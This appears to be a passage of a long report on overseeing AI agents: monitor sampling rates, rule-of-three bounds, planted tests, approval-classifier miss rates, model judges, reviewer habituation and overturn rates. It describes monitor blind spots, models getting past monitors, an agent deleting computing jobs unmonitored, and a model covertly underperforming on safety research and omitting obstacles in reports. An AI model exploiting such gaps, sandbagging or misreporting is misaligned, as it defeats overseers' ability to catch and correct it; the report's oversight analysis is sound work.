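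Coverage, the share of traffic that monitors read, can be the smallest term in the calculation. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a cybersecurity blog, lists this share for different kinds of the company's internal traffic. For some output from the most common agent tools, the monitor read everything, but it read only 0.2% of other traffic with signs of tool use. The cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models all happened on traffic sampled at 0.2%.

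An agent's work usually consists of many exchanges, which somewhat raises the chance that the system samples at least one of them. If it samples each exchange independently with probability *s*, that chance is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k* for *k* exchanges. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, the chance is about 18% for 100 exchanges. At 25%, the rate for some coding agents, it is 94% for just ten. But a destructive command may occupy only one exchange, and at 0.2% a monitor with 90% recall would flag it about once in 550 cases.

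### Sampling the actions that the monitor did not flag

In the revised version of the laboratory, staff read 150 flags and 50 unflagged actions. If they choose the flags at random, they find about 1.3 harmful actions a day instead of 1.8, so by this measure the revised version is worse. The loss is smaller if they read the highest scores first. Under the bell-curve assumption, the top 150 flags contain 7.3 harmful actions and the top 200 contain 7.6. The 50 flags they skip are mostly false alarms, so staff lose little by reading unflagged actions instead.

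The monitor is assumed to miss one harmful action a day. Staff draw 50 of the day's 98,991 unflagged actions, so they would find a missed one about every 1,980 days, or once in more than five years. That is too rare for the sample to be useful for catching individual harmful actions, but its purpose is to check whether the monitor misses far more than the engineers believe.

Suppose staff sample for 30 days, read 1,500 unflagged actions and find nothing harmful. This does not mean there was nothing to find. If a share *p* of the unflagged actions is harmful, the chance of drawing *n* in a row without finding one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest *p* that is still plausible at the usual 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

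(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. With 1,500 clean samples, the bound is 0.2% of the 98,991 unflagged actions each day. After a month of sampling, the laboratory therefore still cannot rule out that the monitor misses about 198 harmful actions a day, although it believes the monitor misses one.

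Staff can estimate from a random sample of flags that the monitor flags about nine harmful actions a day. If it also missed 198 a day, its recall would be 9 in 207, or about 4%. A month of clean samples is therefore consistent with a recall of 90% and, just barely, with a recall of 4%.

The sample is much better at revealing large failures, as the chances of finding at least one example in 30 days show.

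| Harmful actions missed per day | Expected number in 1,500 samples | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 0.15 | 14% |
| 100 | 1.5 | 78% |
| 198 | 3.0 | 95% |
| 500 | 7.6 | More than 99.9% |

If the agents picked up a harmful habit that the monitor scored as harmless, and repeated it 500 times a day, staff in the revised version would probably discover it within a week. This ability to discover patterns, rather than single actions, is the main advantage the laboratory gets in exchange for not reading some of the harmful actions that were flagged.

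More sampling lowers the bound only slowly. To bound the rate of missed actions at 1 in 100,000, staff would need about 300,000 clean samples. That would take more than 16 years at 50 samples a day, or about four years if staff stopped reading flags and used all 200 daily reviews for sampling. Even that bound would allow roughly one missed action a day. No feasible amount of human sampling can show that a monitor misses nothing, so a laboratory whose agents could do catastrophic harm with a single action needs some other protection against that action.

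Finding one harmful action in a sample of 1,500 also leaves the daily total uncertain. The estimate is about 66 missed actions a day, but the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, or 313 a day. Staff should then search the records for similar cases, which is much faster than waiting for the next random draw.

All these bounds depend on staff drawing the samples at random, the rate of missed harm staying the same during the month, and the reviewers recognising a harmful action when they read it. If they recognise only half of the harmful actions, the bound doubles to nearly 400 a day.

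Anthropic does some checking of this kind. According to its April 2026 report, researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and automated tests. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts by methods that did not depend on a model's score, such as random selection or text search, and found few important misses. This is reassuring about common failures. But a text search finds only what somebody thought to search for, so calculating a bound would require knowing how many transcripts they drew at random.

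### Planted tests

Random sampling is slow because real harmful actions are rare. Staff can avoid this delay by planting their own examples. These can be records of actions that no agent carries out, so the test need not damage anything.

Suppose the laboratory plants 10 examples a day for 30 days and the monitor flags 270 of the 300. The estimated recall is 90%. The margin of error at the 95% level is

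1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300) ≈ 0.034,

or 3.4 percentage points either way. A month of planted tests therefore puts recall between about 87% and 93%, where a month of random sampling could barely exclude 4%.

The estimate holds only for harms like the planted ones. If half of the laboratory's real harmful actions are of a kind nobody thought to plant, and the monitor flags only 10% of those and 90% of the rest, its real recall is 50%. The planted tests will still give 90%, and planting more examples of the same kinds would not reveal the error.

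Anthropic's results show that the share of misbehaviour a monitor catches depends greatly on the examples used to test it. A monitor that read only the agent's output flagged 96% or 97% of conversations from a set of tests in which models pursue a hidden side task. The same monitor flagged 72% of artificial examples of reasoning, which the company had produced by prompting a model to take on a misaligned character. Nobody knows what share of real misbehaviour it would flag. A laboratory could make its monitor look more effective by publishing only the higher figure.

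Planting several kinds of harm and reporting each separately is better, but it makes each figure less precise. If the 300 examples consist of six kinds with 50 of each, the margin of error for a kind with 90% recall is about 8 points, instead of 3.4 for all 300 together. The laboratory may still prefer six rough figures to one precise average, because an average can hide a kind that the monitor nearly always misses.

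Other industries test people in this way. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray displays to measure how often they notice them. US clinical laboratories must process test samples alongside those from real patients or face sanctions. The regulator knows the results for the test samples, but the laboratories don't. Pistillo and colleagues cite both examples in support of a similar test for AI companies, which would measure the share of planted flaws that get past both the monitors and the human reviewers.

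This share can look very different from the monitor's own error rate. In the revised version of the laboratory, the ten planted examples add nine flags a day, which makes 1,018. Staff read 150 of them, so if they choose at random, only about 40 of the 300 planted examples reach a person in the month. The monitor has caught 90% of the examples, and 87% of them have got past the whole arrangement. Both numbers could appear in a truthful report, and only the second one tells a judge what people had a chance to stop. (Whether the reviewers recognised the 40 they saw would need a test of its own.)

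Pistillo and colleagues add that detection rates are plausibly lower in real conditions than in such tests, because people and AI models both behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. The laboratory therefore has reason to make planted examples resemble ordinary work, to spread them over the day, and to treat 90% as more likely too high than too low.

### Choosing what to sample

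Similarly, financial auditors cannot check every invoice, so they commonly examine the largest or riskiest items one by one and take a sample of the others. In one standard method, monetary unit sampling, every dollar has the same chance of selection, so an invoice for $50,000 is a hundred times as likely to be in the sample as one for $500. The method uses the same factor of three, so an auditor needs about 3/0.02, or 150, selections without an error to conclude with 95% confidence that errors make up no more than 2% of the total value.

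An auditor can accept a bound of 2% because accounts can contain some errors and still give a fair picture of a business. The laboratory often cannot, since a single deletion may destroy a year's work. But it can copy the auditor's practice of checking most closely where errors would do the most harm. Suppose 2,000 of the unflagged actions each day alter original data, and staff take all 50 of their daily samples from these. If they find no harmful actions in 30 days, the bound is still 0.2%, but it now applies to 2,000 actions and so allows for at most 4 missed harmful actions a day.

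The rest of the agents' work would then go unexamined, and the laboratory might be wrong about where the danger is. A compromise would be to take 40 samples a day from the sensitive group and 10 from everything else. The monthly bounds would be 5 missed harms a day in the sensitive group and about 970 elsewhere. People can decide in advance whether 970 is tolerable, based on what the worst of those actions could do, and revise that decision later.

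*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) considers the same arrangement as part of a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm. In its hypothetical example, an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' messages and flag plans for a bombing. The system also records the conversations that the agent does not flag, and people check samples of both the flagged and unflagged conversations. If the agent misses threats, they can make it more sensitive to certain terms, add new terms or update the model.

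Barrett and colleagues then ask how this could fail. People might miscalculate the error rates from their samples, and so change the system wrongly or fail to change it when they should. The laboratory could easily make this mistake. On an average day, reviewers in the revised version read 200 actions and find 1.3 harmful ones, or about 0.7%. Someone who applied that rate to all 100,000 actions would conclude that there were 670 harmful actions a day, when there are ten. Flagged and unflagged actions need different weights. Each flagged action that staff read at random stands for about 7 flagged actions, and each unflagged action they read stands for about 1,980 unflagged ones.

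Sampling also fails if it is predictable, because the sampled outputs may then be better than the rest. Staff should draw the 50 actions by a random process the agents can't access, rather than taking, say, the first 50 after lunch.

Even a correct finding can lead to a bad correction. In one scenario that Barrett and colleagues describe, the agent has discovered better signs of a bomb plot than the terms people chose. People see from their samples that it ignores some of those terms and force it to use them, which makes the system more dangerous. Before staff change a threshold or an instruction in response to a sample, they should run the old and new settings on the same past cases and compare what each one flags.

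The agency in the example has another check, which requires no reviews. When it learns of a threat from another source, it can see whether the agent flagged it. A laboratory has such sources too, because colleagues notice missing files and broken results. According to the commentary on Anthropic's August report, the company learned from missing computing jobs that an unmonitored agent had deleted a large number of them. If colleagues at the laboratory reported 12 damaging actions in a year and the monitor had flagged only 6 of them, its recall for damage that people notice would be around 50%, with a plausible range from 21% to 79%. Twelve cases are too few for a good estimate, but enough to show that the 90% from the planted tests did not hold for this kind of harm.

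## Checking that the monitor deserves trust

A monitor that flags 90% of planted examples but only half of the damage that colleagues notice is reliable by the first measure but not the second. Its operators may still call it trusted, because they can use the word in at least three senses, and a monitor can deserve trust in one sense but not the others. They may mean that the model is too weak to do serious harm itself, that it has done well in tests, or that its judgements follow the reasons they care about.

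### Weak, reliable or responsive

Most of the evidence that a monitor is too weak to do serious harm comes from before it is put into use, when operators test what the model can do and limit what it can access. A model that can only read records and return scores has few ways to cause damage directly. Using the monitor adds little to this evidence, because a model that has caused no trouble for a year may never have had the opportunity to cause any.

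A monitor can be safe because it is weak and still be useless, as a program that scored every action as harmless would be. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that approves or denies risky actions in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. It ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting, although more powerful models were better at detecting risks and working out what the user wanted. An operator who picks a weak monitor for safety may therefore lose some accuracy.

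Evidence that the monitor is reliable can come from test cases before launch, and from planted tests, random samples and damage reports during operation. This evidence covers only the cases that somebody tested.

A responsive monitor changes its judgement when the relevant reasons change, as the tracking condition requires. Operators can test this by altering one fact in a case, such as whether the user gave permission. Anthropic's engineers did something similar while building the classifier that approves or blocks actions in Claude Code. They tried a version that received the agent's commands but none of the user's messages. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that this version missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. It could not respond to the requests that made those actions acceptable. Tests before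 launch can cover only the reasons that people have thought of, so operators also need to test during operation for reasons that arise later, such as the failure of a colleague's backup.

### How often approval models miss dangerous actions

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published miss rates for models that approve agents' actions in place of the user. Claude Code's classifier has a quick stage, which errs towards blocking, and a slower stage that reasons about whatever the quick one blocked. On 10,000 real actions, adding the slower stage reduced the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%, but on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. At 100,000 actions a day, the quick stage alone would raise about 8,500 false alarms and the two stages together about 400, so a laboratory that can read only 200 a day would have to accept the extra misses.

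With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%. It may also be higher than the measured rate, because the test included only actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards, which left out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. These were failures of responsiveness more than of detection. Anthropic tried to fix them by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every wording it tried made the classifier worse overall.

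For a larger study in August, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so the study shows only that the classifier does better than an inattentive person. Apollo Research also tested the classifier with artificial attacks. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it, but Anthropic warns against expecting the same rate in real use.

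Codex runs most actions inside a sandbox, a closed environment with limited access, and its approval model judges only requests to act outside the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 went to the model, which denied seven. It denied 90.3% of artificial examples in which an agent did more than its user wanted, and 99.3% of those in which planted instructions had misled the agent. Trębacz and colleagues also report that it approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. That figure measures convenience more than safety, because if users approved some dangerous requests by reflex, a perfect reviewer would deny those requests and score lower.

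Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much less favourable result from a stress test with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests.

| Test | Missed |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, 52 real actions beyond the user's wishes | 17% |
| Claude Code, 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| Claude Code, 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Claude Code, Apollo's artificial attacks after improvements | 7% |
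| Claude Code, 128 ambiguous requests | 81% |
| Codex, artificial actions beyond the user's wishes | 9.7% |
| Codex, artificial cases with planted instructions | 0.7% |

Claude Code's miss rate ranges from 5.7% to 81% across tests. Changes to the classifier may explain some of this range, but the choice of cases probably explains most of it. Before using one of these figures, a laboratory has to work out which test most resembles its own agents' work, and it may find that none is similar enough.

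A low incident rate after launch can also mislead. *RADAR at Meta* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Meta's automatic code reviewer examined more than 535,000 changes and put more than 331,000 into use. Those changes had one-fiftieth the incident rate of changes that people had reviewed. But the system takes each change's risk into account, so people presumably got the riskier changes, and some of the difference would have appeared even if the automatic reviewer were no better than a person.

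### Models as judges

Developers also use models to decide which actions were harmful. Anthropic's comparison of manual approval with the classifier, for example, depends on the accuracy of a model that graded real Claude Code sessions flagged by the company's safety systems. That model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier.

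Models agree with people fairly well on simple labels. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), two models classified how AI systems respond when a user disagrees with them, and each matched about 82% of 320 human labels. Both were nearly perfect at identifying apologies. They were worst at judging what happened to the disputed claim, and the two human annotators also agreed least on that question.

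Strong models can disagree even about something simple. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) asked three models whether an answer contained a refusal or any warning. It predicted that every pair of judges would agree at least 85% of the time, but GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 agreed on only 77% of the answers. When two judges give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong, so the two models' error rates must add up to at least 23%. A laboratory can use the same reasoning without human labels by running a second monitor on the same actions and counting disagreements. Agreement between the monitors proves less, since both may be wrong.

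Human labels also contain errors. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, an OpenAI researcher describes dismissing comments from the company's AI code reviewer, then discovering after an hour's work that the comments were correct. A labeler with two minutes per case would have marked them as false alarms.

Judges also tend to favour their own work. This is difficult to measure, because a model that prefers its own answer may have written the best one. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) therefore compares a model's ranking of its own medical answer with outside judges' rankings of the same answer. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. Hiding the models' names hardly helps, since the bias was about 8% smaller when the judges could see them.

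The evidence on related models is more mixed. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of models that judge image descriptions, every model favoured itself, and 9 of 12 pairings within the Qwen family showed a preference for relatives, compared with about six expected by chance. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges favoured models that behave like them, related or not. But in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where models judged feedback on short stories, the biases were small, and one Qwen judge was slightly harsher on its own family than the other judges were.

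Most of these judges were comparing answers, so their bias cannot be converted into a miss rate for harmful actions. Code review is closer to monitoring, and in data on 248,641 proposed code changes, summarised by Vaughan (2026), AI reviewers left fewer comments on code written by their own product. They may have been too lenient, or the code may have had fewer of the faults they look for. A monitor may also miss the faults it shares with the agent. In an experiment described in *Alignment and Control* (2026), checking models built from a faulty model were worse at detecting that model's particular fault.

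### The TASTE study

To catch bad work as well as dangerous commands, a monitor for research agents must be able to judge research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures one part of this ability, which is choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research.

They started with 93 proposals written by researchers and had Claude Opus 4.6 infer questions that could have motivated them. They added some questions of their own and discarded weak ones, which left 45. Opus 4.6 then wrote 135 new proposals in response to those questions. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each set, first alone and then in pairs, and could revise their scores after discussing them.

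Before discussion, the researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement reached 68% for judgements that a researcher had discussed and felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only such judgements, and only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. They also limited each proposal to at most ten pairs. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

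They estimated human performance at 77% by comparing these labels with scores from researchers who had not taken part in the discussion. In many pairs, no single outside researcher had scored both proposals, so they combined scores from two people. The more usual method, which counts only pairs where one outside researcher scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers just 50 pairs. Both figures measure human performance on cases chosen because the answer seemed clear, not on research proposals in general.

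The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' preferred proposal 60% of the time, and the lowest score was about 41%. With 92 pairs, scores between roughly 40% and 60% are hard to distinguish from guessing, and only Fable 5 narrowly exceeded that range. The comparison with people is not quite equal, because the researchers could discuss their judgements and the models could not.

Two weaknesses explain part of the models' poor results. Swapping the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the motivating question, although both they and the researchers had been told not to focus on this. When the question was removed, the models improved by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs.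 If that figure and its overall score of 60% come from the same runs, it got only about a quarter of the 18 right, which is worse than guessing.

Baig and colleagues think that future models could do as well as people. In their tests, however, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. A laboratory therefore cannot assume that a more capable monitor will be a better judge of research.

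There is less evidence on how well a weak monitor judges the work of a stronger agent. TASTE comes closer to testing the reverse, and Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 scored near chance even though they are successors of the model that wrote the proposals. OpenAI found that stronger models are better at reviewing risky actions. This suggests that a weak monitor loses accuracy, but it doesn't show how much is lost when the agent is much more capable than the monitor.

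### Forbidden commands and unsound research

To recognise a forbidden command, a monitor needs information about what the command does, what it would affect and what the user permitted. The record often contains all of this, and a person can usually check the verdict soon afterwards. But the soundness of research can depend on what earlier studies found, or on whether a method will work under untested conditions. In TASTE, 23% of the researchers' disagreements came from different expectations about such matters, and 21% from weighing a proposal's importance, feasibility and novelty differently. Only 17% came from misreading the text, and closer reading would settle few of the other disagreements.

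Good writing can also hide weak research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by six language models with papers that researchers published later. Experts who did not know which were which rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. A monitor that judged proposals by their presentation would let many weak ones through.

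An agent may also do bad research by leaving work undone, which gives a monitor no suspicious command to find. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes an OpenAI report on a test in which the model received matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as capabilities work. GPT-6 Astra met about 10% of a hidden list of requirements when the work was described as safety research, compared with 16% when it was described as capabilities work. OpenAI's researchers had first noticed the problem in ordinary work, and the company's monitors had not flagged it in most of those sessions. OpenAI has no evidence that the model did this strategically, but either way a laboratory's monitor would report nothing wrong.

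### When trust lapses

Evidence about a monitor applies to one model with one set of instructions, watching particular agents do particular work. If any of these changes, the evidence may be out of date.

| Change | Too weak to do serious harm | Reliable in tests | Responsive to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| New agent | Usually still holds | Lapses until tested on the new agent's actions | Needs checking on new kinds of case |
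| New tasks | Holds unless the monitor gets more access | Lapses for those tasks | Lapses where different reasons matter |
| Updated monitor | Lapses | Lapses | Lapses |
| Changed instructions | Usually still holds | Lapses until old and new tests are repeated | Lapses for the reasons affected |

A monitor's good test results can become invalid when the agent changes, even if the monitor stays the same. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could get past existing monitors in tests that instructed it to, although it was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions overall. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at getting past monitors in some tests, and more often failed to mention known obstacles when reporting its work. A laboratory that switched to the newer agent would have to test its monitor again.

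OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that seeing no failures in its own alignment tests does not establish reliability in other settings. The same problem arises when a monitor faces new tasks. If the laboratory's agents begin to handle personal data, a year of good results on file deletions is little evidence that the monitor will notice a privacy breach.

An update to the monitor usually brings losses as well as gains. When Apollo retested Claude Code's classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the updated version caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Changing a monitor's settings can also affect its performance. Fable 5's TASTE score was 48% at low reasoning effort and 60% at the maximum, so a laboratory that reduced the effort to save money would be running a monitor it had not tested. An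 organisation that rewrites the rules of Claude Code's classifier would also be running an untested monitor, because Anthropic's published miss rates come from tests of its own version.

In the fixed version of the laboratory, all the evidence that the monitor is reliable dates from before launch, and staff would not find out if it no longer held. In the revised version, staff can renew this evidence with planted tests and random samples. They should also keep the cases where the monitor's judgement depended on a particular reason, and rerun them after every change.

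### An imperfect monitor with other safeguards

Defenders of automated monitoring can reply that no safeguard is perfect, and that a monitor only needs a known error rate and other protections behind it. Anthropic argues that its classifier, which has a miss rate of 17%, is a large improvement for someone who would otherwise let an agent run without any checks, but may be a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action.

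The reply is sound if the laboratory recently measured the monitor's error rate on cases like those its agents produce, if other safeguards catch what the monitor misses, and if people can accept the remaining harm. Suppose the agents take ten harmful actions a day and the monitor misses 17% of them, or 1.7 a day. If backups can fully repair the damage from 99% of those, the laboratory suffers a lasting loss about once every two months. Its managers can decide whether to accept that or spend more on backups.

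This multiplication assumes that the backups are as likely to work on the actions the monitor misses as on any others, but real safeguards may fail on the same actions. In Anthropic's study with paid testers, the classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If the testers had refused those as often as the other dangerous commands, they would have refused about 16, but they refused only six. Adding a person as inattentive as these testers behind the classifier would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

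How much harm people can accept also depends on the action. A laboratory may tolerate one lost file every two months, but not one release of dangerous material in ten years. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

The reply does not yet hold for judgements about research. Even the best model in the TASTE study disagreed with the experts on 40% of pairs, all of which an expert had found easy to rank. Nobody has a comparable figure for finished research, and repeating the work, the main safeguard behind the monitor, may take as long as the original experiment. The laboratory could let a well-tested monitor guard its files while people decide which of its agents' results to believe.

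## Checking that human review changes anything

Having people judge research or approve flagged actions protects a laboratory only if they sometimes disagree with the machine. Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) gave an early reason to doubt that they will. She observed that engineers install an automatic controller because it does a job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to make sure it is doing the job well. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, because the operator cannot check the controller's decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Operators also lose practice while the machine does the work, so they are least prepared when it fails.

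In 2022 Ben Green similarly argued that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms assume that people can do the overseeing, and can give officials false confidence in a faulty system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, reviewed this assumption and others in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The EDPS rejects the idea that a person and a machine together necessarily do better than either alone. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* cites a supporting analysis of 106 experiments, in which teams of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone.

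### How reviewers come to miss things

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without looking for evidence against it. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI system's suggested classifications. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, however experienced they were. A reviewer in the laboratory who sees the monitor's score before reading a case could be influenced in the same way. A low score could be especially harmful in the random sample, because that sample exists to check the monitor.

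Reviewers also become less attentive as they work. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on aviation security, reports a study in which the share of prohibited items that airport screeners detected fell by 2% after ten minutes of heavy work, then fell faster as the shift went on. Screeners also detect a smaller share of threats when threats are rare, because they become more willing to judge a bag harmless. The laboratory's reviewers open about 112 flags for each harmful action, so they have good reason to expect that the next one is harmless too.

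Over a longer period, a system's success can make people careless. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, suggest that people rely on a system more each time it works, and that severe failures are too rare to correct this reliance. They offer this as a hypothesis and do not measure the effect.

Sending more cases to people can make the problem worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that escalates five actions a day with one that escalates 500. The second looks safer, but by the three-hundredth harmless request its reviewer may be approving out of habit. This is an illustration, not a measurement, but there is evidence of damage from actual use. In 105 of the 290 reports of file incidents in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), the user's review was part of the problem. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval,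 often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed the command that would run a script but not what the script would do to the user's files. (Some reports involved both.)

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people who had each reviewed AI-written code changes in public software projects at least ten times. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Inline comments fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. The code changes did not get smaller over time. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

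Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust does, because the reviewers who approved more also tended to comment less. But better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, since reviewers comment largely on faults. Developers updated the agents during the study, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure code quality, so their data could reflect careless reviewers, improving agents or both.

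Reviewers may also lose the ability to judge the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents erodes the skills needed to oversee them. Much of its evidence concerns people using AI for other purposes. One study, for example, found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, a task quite unlike checking an agent's commands. The paper also warns that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, the agents will learn to produce whatever tired reviewers approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. A laboratory that adjusted its monitor to match its reviewers' verdicts would run a similar risk.

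Finally, reviewers may see a problem and approve anyway. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, and advisers had the authority to change the result. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records to find overpayments, many employees processed debt notices without a proper review because their targets rewarded volume. In experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending were no more inclined to follow a fair AI system's recommendations than an unfair one's, and tended to put their company's interests before fairness. Better information would not help such reviewers, who lack what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions.

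### Twenty seconds for each target

A disputed military case shows how little a human approval may involve. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, relying on unnamed intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. In the passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), one officer said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds checking that each target was male before authorising a bombing. According to the report, they did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the system had chosen the target, although they knew that it made errors in about 10% of cases.

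Opinio Juris' *Lavender Unveiled* (2024) quotes more of an officer's account. The officer reported handling dozens of targets a day and having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The check treated any woman on the list as a mistake and could find no other kind of error. If the reported error rate is right, the system would have wrongly marked about five of every 50 targets, and the officer would have approved every man among them.

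Sources cited by Ynetnews said that the army approved extensive use of the system after a random sample showed 90% accuracy. Such a sample can justify using a system as a source of leads. An organisation can also work out from the sample how many errors its reviewers need to find, but the army's reviewers had no means of finding most of them.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the account in a statement to The Guardian. They denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. They described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. They said their directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and their procedures require an individual assessment of the expected military advantage and collateral damage.

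The army and the officers contradict each other about what the system was. Their accounts of the review conflict less, because the army described what its directives require and the officers described what they did. Analysts could be ordered to examine a target independently and still spend 20 seconds on it. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully assess the reports without access to the army's systems. Records of how long officers spent on each target, which intelligence they opened and how many targets they rejected would settle much of the dispute about the review. A laboratory can collect the same information about its own reviewers.

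### What a low overturn rate can mean

The most obvious figure to collect is the overturn rate, the share of cases in which a reviewer changes the outcome. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS accepts that this may reflect trust in a useful tool but thinks it raises doubts about whether the officers were using their own judgement. The remaining 5% isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because the officers might have corrected nearly all of the system's mistakes or overruled it when it was right.

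An organisation also has to say whose decision the reviewer overturns. Suppose the laboratory's flagged actions go ahead unless a reviewer stops them, and staff read 200 flags a day and stop an average of 1.8 actions. They overturn the agents' choices in 0.9% of cases and the monitor's flags in the other 99.1%. A report could present the second figure as evidence of strong independence, but almost all flags are false alarms, and a reviewer who released every action without reading it would overturn 100% of the flags.

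Let *h* be the share of reviewed actions that are harmful, *d* the share of harmful actions that reviewers recognise and stop, and *s* the share of harmless actions that they stop by mistake. The overturn rate *o* is then

*o* = *hd* + (1 − *h*)*s*.

The laboratory can observe *o*, but many combinations of the other three produce the same figure. Here are two of them, with *s* set to zero.

| | Attentive reviewers | Rubber stamp |
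|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions among 200 flags | 2 | 18 |
| Share that reviewers recognise | 90% | 10% |
| Actions stopped per day | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Overturn rate | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Harmful actions released per day | 0.2 | 16.2 |
| Expected catches among 30 planted cases | 27 | 3 |

Planted cases distinguish the two because the laboratory knows which cases are harmful and can measure *d* directly. Thirty cases are enough to tell these reviewers apart, but too few to estimate *d* precisely.

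The laboratory should plant harmless cases as well. Otherwise a reviewer who stopped everything would get a perfect score. Harmless cases also provide an estimate of *s*, and the laboratory can then work out how common harmful actions are:

*h* = (*o* − *s*) / (*d* − *s*).

Even a small *s* matters. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of harmful actions but wrongly stop 0.5% of harmless ones. An overturn rate of 0.9% would then mean that only about 0.9 of the 200 actions were harmful. Reviewers would stop 0.8 harmful and 1.0 harmless actions a day, so more than half of their interventions would be mistakes.

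The overturn rate is more informative when the system's error rate is known from an independent sample. If a system is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers overturn only 1% of its decisions, they must be missing at least nine-tenths of its errors. But overturning 10% wouldn't show that they had caught the errors, because some or all of the decisions they overturned might have been correct.

### Fictional threats in airport scanners

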